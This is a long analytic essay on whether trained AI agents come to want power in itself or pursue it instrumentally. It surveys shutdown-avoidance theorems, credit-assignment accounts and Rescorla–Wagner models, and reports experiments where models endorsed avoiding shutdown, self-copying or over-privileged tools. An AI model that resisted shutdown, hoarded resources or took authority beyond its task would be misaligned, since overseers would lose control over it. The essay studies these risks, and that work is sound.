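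The argument depends most on its last premise. Suppose an agent rents extra computers for a large job, finishes it and gets rewarded. The reward may strengthen a tendency to rent computers when a job needs them, or a tendency to get computers whenever possible. Either would have produced the same action. Turner points out that the usual kinds of feedback don't distinguish between them, whether they score the result or check that each step looks reasonable. Training will favour the first tendency only if it includes tasks where getting more computers doesn't help and reduces the agent's reward. Renting slightly too many may barely reduce the reward, so a mild version of the drive could persist through quite a lot of training, though hoarding that greatly reduces the reward probably wouldn't.

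### How a means becomes wanted

Turner's argument lacks a detailed account of how something useful becomes wanted in itself. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, has proposed a mechanism for how this happens in the brain, and he expects it would carry over to AI systems built along similar lines.

Byrnes initially took his first smartphone out of his pocket only because he wanted to check Twitter. The thought "I'll take out my phone and then check Twitter" appealed to him only because of its second half. After enough repetitions, taking out the phone had become something he wanted to do, and he found himself doing it without knowing why.

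The change happens through credit assignment, the process by which a learner works out what to credit for a reward. As a first approximation, Byrnes says, the credit goes to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives. If you are thinking about reaching for your phone when something pleasant happens, reaching for your phone becomes a bit more appealing. He thinks the brain doesn't deeply distinguish instrumental preferences (for things that have been useful) from final ones (for things wanted as ends). Once a thought has acquired value, the brain uses that value in the same way wherever it came from. Nothing in a preference refers back to its original purpose, so the preference can outlast that purpose.

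Byrnes adds some qualifications. What gets credit for a reward depends on timing and on built-in biases. Rats easily learn to feel sick at a taste that came before vomiting and to freeze at a sound that came before a shock, but they don't easily learn to link tastes with shocks or sounds with vomiting. The first idea that predicts a reward well also tends to keep the credit, since the reward is then no longer a surprise for a later idea to explain. And credit depends far more on experience than on hearsay. People become addicted to cocaine by taking it, not by reading about it. If AI agents are similar, one that has only read that money is useful wouldn't come to want money in this way, though it could still include money in its plans.

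An AI need not mix means and ends. Byrnes can vaguely imagine a system that records where each preference came from, tracing "take out phone" back to "Twitter" and then to some original drive. He doubts the records would change what the system does, but they might help people understand it.

Means can also become ends more directly, through the reward itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that common methods for learning a reward function from people's choices fail to separate what people value from what they use to get it. It gives a simple example in which an agent trained on the resulting reward behaves very badly.

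### From one lever to power in general

Sign-tracking gives some support to Byrnes's mechanism. Rats will work to see a lever that accompanied their food but never helped them get it. If an object can become wanted just by accompanying a reward, then something that helps produce the reward, and so accompanies it at least as regularly, should be able to become wanted too.

Pulling out a phone without knowing why is weaker evidence of wanting, because it may be only a habit. To show that someone wants the phone itself, we would need to see them do something new to get it, as the rats did for the lever.

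Neither example shows that the wanted means will be general. A phone is about as general a tool as most people own, but Byrnes came to want a particular movement of the hand, not general tools. In another of his examples, someone who unexpectedly wins a prize may credit their hard work and skill or their lucky underwear. Credit assignment can pick either, even though only the hard work will help with other prizes.

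The best argument that training produces a want for general means, such as computing time, is that they recur across tasks. Suppose an agent is trained on 1,000 tasks, each with its own screen layout and file names, and 300 of them require it to get more computing time first. Getting more computing time is credited 300 times, while a file name that appears in one task is credited once, so the agent should end up wanting computing time much more strongly than any of the local details.

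This works only if the agent represents the 300 cases as the same thing. In one task it may fill in a request form, in another rent a server, and in a third shut down somebody else's program. If the representation active at the moment of reward is "submit the form", the credit is scattered over many small actions, and the agent ends up attached to submitting forms. Byrnes similarly says that people can like only what they already have a concept of. A language model surely has some concept of power, having been trained on so much text about it. But we can't tell from the rat experiments whether that concept is active, and gets the credit, while the model is renting a server.

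*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) treats general drives and local attachments as two outcomes of the same process. It considers a hypothetical future AI system that does a research engineer's work. Because learning, gathering resources and escaping repetitive situations help in so many settings, the system might acquire something like curiosity, a drive to accumulate and a capacity for boredom. It might instead come to want score counters to go up after training on thousands of computer games, and get distracted from its work if someone added a shiny counter to its messaging software.

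Kokotajlo objects that the general drives are a rather specific set among all the things that could correlate with reward. Networks also may not be inclined to learn proxies like the score counter. The goals the developers intended would have earned high reward too, so the system might have learned those instead of either general drives or local proxies. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that local proxies or general drives would feature prominently in the system's goals, and two colleagues gave 80% and 50%. Each estimate covers the two together, so even people who take this process seriously haven't said which outcome they expect.

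### Gwern's objection

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, replied to Turner that the supposed new danger is just instrumental convergence. Turner had predicted that, in systems built by roughly 2027, it would be easy to steer agents toward seeking power compared with other goals, and that in situations unlike their training, agents would seek power in ways that didn't seem to belong to any larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions were already true and would hold for any flexible, intelligent agent, whether or not it wanted power for its own sake.

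Gwern argues that a sensible planner gathers resources without knowing what they are for. People buy insurance and keep savings, and programmers add checks for errors that will probably never occur. Most of these precautions go unused, but some turn out to be needed. An agent that serves huge numbers of people will get strange requests, so it should likewise keep some money and computing time in reserve. Without such habits it would give up whenever a machine failed or a price rose slightly, and Gwern thinks it would be no use to anyone. So when Turner's agent buys computing time "just in case", it may simply be prudent.

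Gwern also doubts that the distinction means much inside the agent. At some level, every agent stops deliberating and acts. You could say that a muscle "wants" to contract when a nerve signals it, but the movement still serves the person's purpose. If some circuits "want" power in that sense, and together they make the agent prudent, he sees nothing to worry about beyond ordinary instrumental convergence.

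Another reader paraphrased Turner's reply in the discussion. According to the paraphrase, Turner said that Gwern had it backwards, because the circuits are machinery without desires of their own and the agent built from them is what wants power. Turner added that the agent seeks power because training left it that way, not because a broader plan requires it. Gwern answered that he didn't understand the reply and would have to reread a good deal of Turner's work to discuss it further. Another commenter suggested that such an agent might seek too much power because seeking power had so often worked, but thought that this still sounded instrumental.

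Gwern is right that the predictions don't separate the two accounts. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added a short instruction to 76 test scenarios that invited behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying oneself. One model, Qwen3-30B Instruct, proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 81.7% of its answers when told to protect its ability to finish the job, and in 2.8% when told to be open and accept being overridden. The model was as easy to steer away from power as toward it. Turner's prediction also compares power with other goals, and the experiment didn't test any others.

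But two different motives can produce the same behaviour for years. A miser and a woman saving for a sailing trip may hold the same amount of money until a friend gives her a boat and she no longer needs to save. Gwern's muscles differ from Turner's agent in the same way, because they stop when the person no longer needs the movement. We can distinguish the motives by whether an agent stops gathering resources when it learns that they can't help.

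### Telling a want from a plan

Gathering resources that no current plan uses isn't enough to show that an agent wants resources as such. As Gwern's insurance example shows, the agent may be providing for plans it doesn't have yet. Telling the two apart also requires varying the price and the risk.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of losing a job worth 100 unless it holds spare computing time. The spare time is worth 5 on average, so a planner that cares only about the job buys it at a price of 3 but not at 8. If the planner knows that this is its last job and that the machine can't fail, it won't pay anything. An agent that wants computing time for its own sake may buy in all three cases. A planner that misjudges the risk may also buy too much, so the last case is the best test, because the agent knows that the resource is useless.

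*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model that moved around a small grid to reach a goal. The model did well in grids where it needed a key to open a door on the way. Other grids had a key but no door, or two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The useless keys still systematically influenced what the model did. This looks more like an attachment to a means than like planning, though the model may simply have assumed from other games and stories that keys are worth having. Keys also serve only a narrow range of purposes, so a pull toward them fits scattered attachments at least as well as a general drive.

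The evidence on authority leans toward Gwern's view. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) ran Yang and colleagues' 544 tasks on eight models. Half the tools in each task carried excessive authority, so an agent choosing at random would start with one half the time. The models did so in only 0.2% to 12.9% of tasks. When nothing failed, Qwen3-8B used a high-authority tool in 8.1% of tasks and the larger Qwen3-30B in 6.1%. When the ordinary tools failed on the first try, the two models turned to a high-authority tool too early in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks. They behaved much as an agent would if it wanted to finish the job, since one that wanted authority for its own sake would have little reason to wait for a failure.

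Parkinson and colleagues also labelled every tool with its level of authority. Too-early use of the powerful tools fell by between 3 and 19 percentage points on seven of the models, and the eighth hardly ever used them early anyway. If authority itself attracted the models, making it easier to see should have increased early use. However, the labels called authority a "cost", which is a strong hint to avoid it, and on four of the models they mostly delayed use of the powerful tool until the others had failed.

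The caution that developers train into language models might hide a want for authority, but Yang and colleagues found that one general kind of safety training did little to curb excessive authority. It made two small models refuse far more harmful requests, but their use of powerful tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. A more serious limit is that an agent in these tasks has at most five turns and a single job, so it has little chance to build up power for later, whereas Turner's argument is mostly about agents that can keep what they gain.

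Some researchers expect behaviour to be insufficient and want to look inside the agent. *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) takes up the same problem for survival. It contrasts an agent that maximizes its expected time alive with one that maximizes reward and stays alive only to collect more. With γ as a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less, the two maximize the expected values of

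survival agent: Σ γᵗ × (1 if alive at step t, otherwise 0)

reward agent: Σ γᵗ × (reward at step t).

The two can behave identically as long as staying alive brings reward, so the paper proposes measuring the agent's internal structure rather than its behavior. Turner similarly hopes for training that gives feedback on what happens inside a network as well as on its behavior.

A well-chosen offer can still distinguish these two idealized agents. With γ = 0.9, a point at every step forever is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 points now. Suppose each agent can either carry on forever at half a point per step or take 10 points at once and then shut down. The reward agent takes the 10 points, because carrying on is worth only 5. The survival agent carries on, because that gives it a discounted lifetime of 10 steps instead of 1. A real agent might recognize the offer as a test and choose accordingly,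 in which case only examining its internals could help tell which kind it is.

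## The case that any attachment makes power useful to an agent that plans

Suppose training leaves one agent attached to a green light, another to the layout of a test file and a third to submitting forms. None of them wants power, but the first can see its light only while it is running and someone pays for the electricity, and the other two have similar needs. If these agents can plan, each has a reason to stay switched on and to get some control over its surroundings. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't require a drive for power as such, so defenders of the planning reading can accept that learned wants are scattered.

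Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. Bostrom holds that an agent's intelligence doesn't determine what it wants, so a very capable AI could want nothing except paperclips or more digits of pi. An agent is more likely to get whatever it wants if it survives, keeps its goals, thinks better, and has better technology and more resources. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means.

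The usefulness of power doesn't by itself show that an agent will seek it, because something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people with most of their aims, but few try to become one, because it would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow uses a similar example to draw this distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*. An agent that wants only to bring you milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to gather resources.

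### A fork with four outcomes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their model has a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. An optimal agent chooses the actions that bring the most reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the rewards assigned to the states, and look for actions that are optimal under most of these assignments.

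They define the power of a state as the value an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many reward functions:

power of a state = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of (best achievable value from the state − reward for being there now).

The subtraction removes the reward that the agent gets for being in its starting state. The multiplier stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

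An agent at a fork can go left to a single outcome, A, or right to a hub that leads to B, C or D. It stays for good in whichever outcome it picks, and it is patient enough not to mind the extra step through the hub. If the four outcomes' rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four lie behind the hub, so the agent goes right 75% of the time, though it has no interest in the hub itself. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2 and the hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

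The argument also works without a random draw. Any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the largest reward behind the hub. Turner and colleagues mean a count of this kind when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action.

The agent's preference for the hub depends on looking ahead. With γ at 0, the agent cares only about the next state, so it compares A with the hub itself and is equally likely to go either way. A creature that approached whatever attracted it most at that moment would show no general bias toward keeping its options open.

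The odds also change if training makes most agents want the same thing. Suppose 90% of the agents from some training environment are attached to a green light, the light is at A, and the other 10% have random goals. Only 7.5% of the agents now go right. If the light is at B instead, 97.5% go right, but a path that led only to B would suit most of those equally well. In both cases, 18 of the 24 possible assignments still favour the hub, but that count no longer predicts what the agents do, because training has made some assignments much more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

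The best-known application is to shutdown. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, much like A, whereas an agent that stays on can reach many other states. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown. Similarly, Pac-Man will avoid an adjacent ghost under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

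Even an optimal agent with random goals doesn't always head for more power. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, one path leads to a place with three possible outcomes, and another leads directly to a place with only two of them. The first place offers more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going there is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the two outcomes available from the second.

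### Agents that aren't optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, and they needn't be trying to maximize reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a looser condition called retargetability. Every decision procedure has settings, such as a reward function, that steer the agent's choice. The procedure is retargetable toward the hub if, whenever the settings send the agent to A, some rearrangement of them would send it to the hub. If there are always n such rearrangements, and they never produce duplicates, then at least n times as many settings lead to the hub as to A. At the fork, you can swap A's reward with the reward for B, C or D, so n is 3 and at least three settings in four lead to the hub.

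Some very crude agents meet this condition. For example, a Pac-Man controlled by a dial numbered from 1 to 6 has no goals, but he walks into the ghost only at 1 and survives at the other five settings. The theorem doesn't apply to a Pac-Man who walks into the ghost at every setting, because he isn't retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect more powerful training methods to be more retargetable, since people want AI systems they can direct to many different tasks.

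Sign-tracking appears to be retargetable only within limits. Rats rarely approach a tone that signals food, so swapping the roles of a lever and a tone doesn't simply swap what they approach. If an AI agent's attachments are equally selective, n could be much smaller than the number of outcomes behind the hub.

Neither theorem shows which goals training will produce. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to fill this gap. They assume the agent learns a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one its developers used. They then consider every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For example, if a game always puts a coin at the end of the level, the agent may have learned to want either the coin or the end of the level.

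A trained agent may have to choose whether to shut down in a situation unlike anything in its training. Suppose its goal gives 5 points for shutting down, which it can collect only once, and 1 point for each visit to a room that it can keep returning to. If all its future visits count as 3 visits now, after discounting, then shutting down is worth 5 points and staying on is worth 3. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 point and staying on is worth 15. Both goals fit the agent's training equally well, because it never encountered either state there. If it can return repeatedly to n such rooms, at least n ÷ (n + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine rooms.

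Krakovna and Kramar need several assumptions to get this result:

- Training gives the agent a goal, picked at random from all the compatible ones.
- The agent cares enough about the future for repeated visits to add up.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent can't get back to any state that it visited in training.

They describe these as simplifications that future work should examine. The random pick is especially doubtful if agents learn to want cues. If the pick is random, the new rooms are unrelated to anything the agent has seen, so a green light makes a room no more likely to attract the agent. An agent that had learned to want green lights would presumably look for them in the new place too. Whether it avoided shutdown would then depend on where the lights were and whether it had to stay on to enjoy them.

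### How weak the bias is

Gallow asks how much we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. Each possible outcome gets its own random desirability, with none favoured in advance. In any one-off choice, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts, even if one is acquiring resources and the other is gardening. Gallow finds only three general biases, toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping her present desires, and toward choices that allow more choices later.

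Gallow's bias toward later choices works like the hub example. Sia can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. She will probably wait on the first day, because her favourite is likely to be one of the many later prizes. Gallow accepts this arithmetic but denies that it supports much of Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If her desires are random, she is more likely to play, because more of her possible plans begin that way. The bias toward having more choices therefore makes her less likely to protect her own life.

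A world without people might also offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents force decisions on her. And an act can be more likely than any of its alternatives and still be unlikely. If you ask people for a number up to a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either.

The bias weakens further if entering the hub carries a penalty. In the fork example, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.25 lowers the chance that the agent goes right from 75% to about 50%. Gallow argues that we can't assume such penalties are small, even for a superintelligent agent that might acquire resources easily, because a penalty is something the agent doesn't want and we claim to know nothing about its desires.

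Even the bias toward keeping one's desires is disputed. Gallow argues that if Sia keeps her desires, she will later choose what she now prefers, while new desires might lead her to choose something else. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that abandoning a goal doesn't mean failing to take the means to a goal one has, because the agent no longer has the abandoned goal.

Random desires are a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance, but we know something about trained agents. Gallow's results limit what follows from rationality alone. They don't show that actual agents will seek little power, because training could favour wants that make power very useful.

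### What the theorems leave out

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the thesis often show only that power would help with many goals, when they need to show that agents are likely to pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents are likely to pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an agent with many scattered attachments might be attached to some things that seizing power would harm.

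The theorems mostly concern avoiding shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

Thorstad also questions how the theorems count outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. If that prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it isn't, because any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

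This objection matters a great deal for agents that want cues. If rooms B, C and D differ only in their wallpaper, an agent that doesn't care about wallpaper has only one distinct outcome behind the hub, and its chance of going right falls from 75% to 50%. An agent's number of options depends on which differences matter to it. A rat that wants one lever might find a thousand rooms without it equally dull, in which case they would count as one option.

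Thorstad's last objection is that reshuffling an agent's values tells us little about the agent. Suppose someone assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options produces many more criminal reshufflings without making crime any more likely. Counting reshufflings would predict what trained agents will do only if training were about as likely to produce one arrangement of values as another.

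That is a strong objection to treating goals as random, but Thorstad also relies on capable agents learning roughly the right values. Thorstad gives the example of an earlier game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them, and points out that any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. But an agent can know something without its wants changing to match. The rats whose levers swapped roles kept pressing the old one, and useless keys influenced even a language model. Better understanding may reduce such attachments, but it doesn't guarantee that they disappear.

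### Options that power can't rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can choose among, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger one. If the larger one extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk to reach it.

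Real choices are rarely so simple, because gaining some options usually means losing others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict which of any two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of control. With four possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one and leave the other three equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An "easy to please" agent values three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. A "hard to please" agent values one at 1 and the rest at 0. Their expected values are:

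| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent does better by ruling out the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent does better by favouring the one good outcome. Which kind of control gives more power therefore depends on what agents want. An agent with a single strong attachment resembles the hard-to-please agent, so it should care most about securing one particular thing and may give up a great deal of general control to get it.

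Tarsney argues that prediction becomes easier when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That is close to the best possible position for an agent with any goal, so it mostly stops mattering which particular options the agent would gain or lose. If AI agents instead exist among many others of comparable strength, as people do, seeking power will usually be risky and will close off other things they want, so the thesis may predict little.

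An agent has less reason to seek even near-absolute power if it already expects to do well without it. Suppose an agent wants only to keep one green light on and already has a 95% chance of doing so. If it would lose the light whenever a bid for absolute power failed, it should make the bid only if the chance of failure is below 5%. With just a 10% chance of keeping the light on, it should accept any chance of failure below 90%. Tarsney accepts that agents may decline to seek power if they already expect to do very well or if the downsides of seeking it are too great.

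Power also needn't come at anyone else's expense. If several friends will each happily accept whatever pizza toppings another suggests, each has complete power over the pizza. Competition begins when agents want different things and won't give way. Scattered attachments might make such conflicts more common, or they might lead agents to want different things they can all have.

### How an agent picks its plans

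In January 2026 Alex Turner, who had led the early work on these theorems, criticized a popular defense of the thesis. Some people in AI safety say that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality, or about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology, so the danger comes from the task, whichever agent takes it on. For example, Rob Bensinger argued in 2023 that a plan picked at random from all those that would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation (running a human mind on a computer) would very probably kill everyone if carried out.

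Turner (2026), in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, replies that Bensinger's claim is about most successful plans, whereas Bostrom's is about most goals. Both claims require an assumption about how an agent gets from a goal to a plan. Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects which action an AI takes next, including its goals, its habits and the way it searches for plans.

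Turner agrees that reality limits what any agent can do. If a hallway has a one-way door to apples at one end and a one-way door to bananas at the other, you can't have both, whatever you want. But the hallway doesn't determine which door you choose. Similarly, suppose the best dangerous plan for some task has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has an 80% chance. An AI that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will choose the dangerous one, but an AI that rules out dangerous plans will accept the lower chance. The 10-point difference is a fact about the world, but whether the AI accepts it depends on the AI's psychology.

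Picking plans at random doesn't avoid the problem, because that is also an assumption about how an AI picks plans. Turner leaves open a weaker conjecture that training that pushes hard for success might by default produce AIs that choose dangerous plans, partly because so many successful plans are dangerous.

A commenter replied that counting plans can still be a good first explanation, and gave the example of two equal containers of gas joined by an open sliding door. If you shut the door, you almost certainly won't trap more than 55% of the particles on the left, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements are that uneven. Someone could in principle build a device that tracked the particles and moved the door to let them through in only one direction, but the explanation still holds for a person who shuts the door without one. The commenter argued that, similarly, an AI's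 ability to favour safe plans doesn't show that the AIs people build will do so, but left open whether AI is really like the gas. Turner answered that the danger would still come partly from how the AI selected its plans, and that how much this mattered would depend on the task.

The gas explanation works because a person who shuts a door isn't sorting the particles, but training does favor some ways of acting over others. If training also attaches agents to cues, it gives them reasons to prefer plans that lead to those cues. That preference isn't necessarily safe, since an agent drawn to a green light may not care what else its plan does, but it does change how useful power is to the agent. If the light is always on and within reach, the agent has little use for control over anything else. If people switch the light off every night, an agent that can plan has a reason to want control of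 the switch, and perhaps of the people.

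## Which of several reward predictors comes to be wanted

Several things usually precede an agent's reward for finishing a job. The agent may have had spare computing time, which it has on many jobs, and a particular form on its screen, which appears only in this one. Both predict the reward. If learning gives most of the credit to the computing time, agents with quite different training could come to want the same thing, which would fit the convergent-drive reading. Each agent will want something different if the form gets most of the credit.

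An animal learns little from a reward it already expects, so what a cue gains from being paired with reward depends on what the other cues already predict. Computing time therefore won't necessarily come to be wanted more than the form, even though it is paired with reward on many jobs and the form on only one.

### One error for all the cues

The standard account of this is a rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Researchers have since applied it far outside animal learning, for example to how people judge correlations, as Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, describe. Navarro, in *RW1972*, sets out the mathematics. The animal adds up the values of all the cues present to get a single expectation. After the outcome, each of those cues changes by

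change in value = learning rate × (reward − total value of all the cues present).

Suppose a light and a tone come on together before a pellet worth 1, both cues start with a value of 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. On the first trial the error is 1, so each cue gains 0.2. On the second trial the animal expects 0.4, so the error is 0.6 and each cue gains 0.12. The gains shrink until each cue is worth 0.5 and the animal fully expects the pellet. If the light had already come before pellets on its own often enough to reach 1, there would be no error left, and the tone would stay at 0 however often it came on with the light before food.

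Psychologists call this blocking. *The fate of redundant cues* (Jones and Pearce, 2014) describes Kamin's demonstration, in which rats first learned that a sound signalled a shock and then received the sound and a light together before the same shock. The light gained very little control over their behaviour. It gained much more in rats that hadn't learned about the sound first, and also when the shock became stronger at the second stage, so that the sound no longer fully predicted it.

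*Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* notes that neural-network models of learning often match the Rescorla-Wagner rule by using the delta rule, which adjusts each active connection in proportion to the network's overall error. Modern agents have deeper networks whose features also change during learning, so the calculations below are only a first approximation for them.

### Ten tasks and one resource

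Suppose an agent practises n tasks in a mixed order. In every task, a general resource S, such as computing time, appears together with a cue C specific to that task, such as a form, and a reward of 1 always follows. All values start at zero, and the agent learns the value of every cue at the same rate.

On any trial, S and the C that is present gain the same amount. S gains in every task and each C gains only in its own, so the value of S always equals the values of all the Cs added together. Learning stops when S + C = 1 in every task, which means that each C has reached 1 − S. So

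S = n × (1 − S), which gives S = n ÷ (n + 1) and C = 1 ÷ (n + 1).

With one task, S and C get 0.5 each, but with ten tasks, S gets 0.91 and each C gets 0.09. An agent that has computing time when it meets an eleventh task will already expect most of the reward, so the new task's form can gain little.

S ends up with most of the value because it started with the same value as the other cues and the agent learned about it in every task. The rewards don't require this outcome, since an agent that gave 0 to S and 1 to every C would predict them equally well. If the agent had become fully attached to the ten forms before it ever had computing time, the computing time would gain no value, just as Kamin's rats learned little about the light.

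Some cues are also easier to learn about than others. For example, a form fills the screen, while a computing allowance may be a number in the corner. Suppose each C gains k times as much per trial as S does. The Cs together are then worth k times as much as S, so n × (1 − S) = k × S, which gives S = n ÷ (n + k).

| Number of tasks | S at equal rates | S when specific cues learn 10 times faster |
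|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

With ten tasks and k at 10, S is worth 0.5, and so is each C. A resource that is ten times slower to learn about needs more than ten tasks to be worth more than the local cues.

There is some reason to expect k to be above 1, at least in animals. Jones and Pearce cite evidence that animals trained on two similar combinations of stimuli come to notice what is unique to each more than what the two share. They also cite an experiment in which rats paid less attention to a cue they had met more often. A resource that turns up in every task is both shared and familiar. The Rescorla–Wagner rule keeps each cue's learning rate fixed, so it doesn't account for these changes in attention.

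The resource also reduces the value only of cues that appear alongside it. Of the 1,000 tasks in the earlier example, 300 needed computing time. By the formula, computing time ends up with a value of 300 ÷ 301, or about 0.997, and the specific cues in those 300 tasks end up at about 0.003 each. In the other 700 tasks, the specific cues reach 1 unless some other common feature is present. Such an agent would value computing time highly and also have 700 local attachments, a mixture that neither reading describes well.

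Local cues also keep some value when tasks give different rewards. If five of the ten tasks give a reward of 1 and five give 3, then S = 20 − 10 × S, so S is about 1.82. The local cues rise to 1.18 in the higher-reward tasks and fall to −0.82 in the lower-reward tasks. The resource's value is close to the average reward of 2, and each local cue's value is the difference between its task's reward and S.

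The order of training matters too. If the agent masters each task before starting the next, S closes half of the remaining gap each time, going from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875. The first task's cue keeps a value of 0.5, while the tenth's gets about 0.001, so the earliest tasks leave the strongest local attachments. If the agent later practises all ten tasks in a mixed order, S returns to 0.91 and each task's cue to 0.09.

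### Holding the resource when no reward comes

So far, S has always come with a task and a reward. Now suppose that S sometimes appears alone, followed by a reward of 1 with probability p. The agent's expectation is then the value of S, so its errors average out to zero only when S = p. In the tasks, S + C must still equal 1, so each C settles at 1 − p. The number of tasks and the value of k no longer affect the final values.

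If reward follows 90% of the time when the agent has computing time and no task cue is present, the value of computing time settles at 0.9 and that of each form at 0.1. If reward follows 10% of the time, computing time settles at 0.1 and each form at 0.9. If it never follows, computing time eventually falls to 0 and the forms hold all the value, even if a thousand tasks share the computing time. Under this rule, a general resource keeps its value only if having it reliably predicts reward by itself.

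S can take a long time to lose its value, however. Each time S appears alone without reward, it loses some value, but the ten tasks then give slightly more reward than the agent expects, which raises S's value again. If the agent practises all ten tasks thoroughly between these appearances, S regains all but 1/11 of each loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, S then needs about 76 unrewarded appearances to lose half its value, compared with about 7 if there were no tasks to restore it. With more tasks, the decline is even slower. An agent could therefore finish training still strongly wanting a resource that it would have stopped wanting with further training.

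Learners may also overvalue S if they learn more from rewards than from disappointments. Jones and Pearce cite experiments in which rats' expectations changed more after food than after its absence. If learning is twice as fast on rewarded trials as on unrewarded ones, the learned value of a resource with a p of 0.2 settles at about 0.33.

### What rats do with a shared cue

In 1968, four years before the rule was published, Wagner and three colleagues ran experiments on relative validity, which is how well a cue predicts an outcome compared with the other cues present. As Jones and Pearce describe the design, every trial paired a stimulus X with either A or B. For one group of rats, reward always followed AX and never followed BX. For the other group, reward followed each pair half the time. Reward therefore followed X equally often in both groups, but X had less control over the rats' behaviour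 in the first group, where A and B predicted whether reward would come.

So a cue that many situations share can end up with less value than a local cue that predicts reward better. In the first group, the rule gives A a value of 2/3, X a value of 1/3 and B a value of −1/3. An agent would be in a similar position if it had computing time both on jobs that succeed and on jobs that fail, and each job had its own cue that predicted the outcome. With ten jobs of each kind, the same algebra gives computing time a value of 10/21, or 0.48, and the cue of each successful job a value of 0.52. Although computing time is present in ten times as many successful jobs as each local cue, it no longer has ten times the value.

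The rule predicts the 1968 result only if learning is faster on rewarded trials than on unrewarded ones. If the rates are equal, X ends up at 0.33 in both groups. If learning is twice as fast on rewarded trials, X reaches 0.44 in the group without a reliable cue and stays at 0.33 in the other.

Jones and Pearce also tested two cues that the rule ranks in the wrong order. They trained 24 rats with sounds, on-screen patterns and sugar water. Sugar followed pattern A, both alone and with sound X. It also followed pattern B with sound Y, but not pattern C with sound Y. Because A already predicts the sugar, the rule gives X a value of 0, while Y gets 1/3. Over two tests, the rats instead went to the sugar well more often for X than for Y, although the second test alone showed no difference. A second experiment, with three groups of 16 rats, produced both this result and the relative-validity result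 under closely matched conditions, and no choice of learning rates lets the rule predict both.

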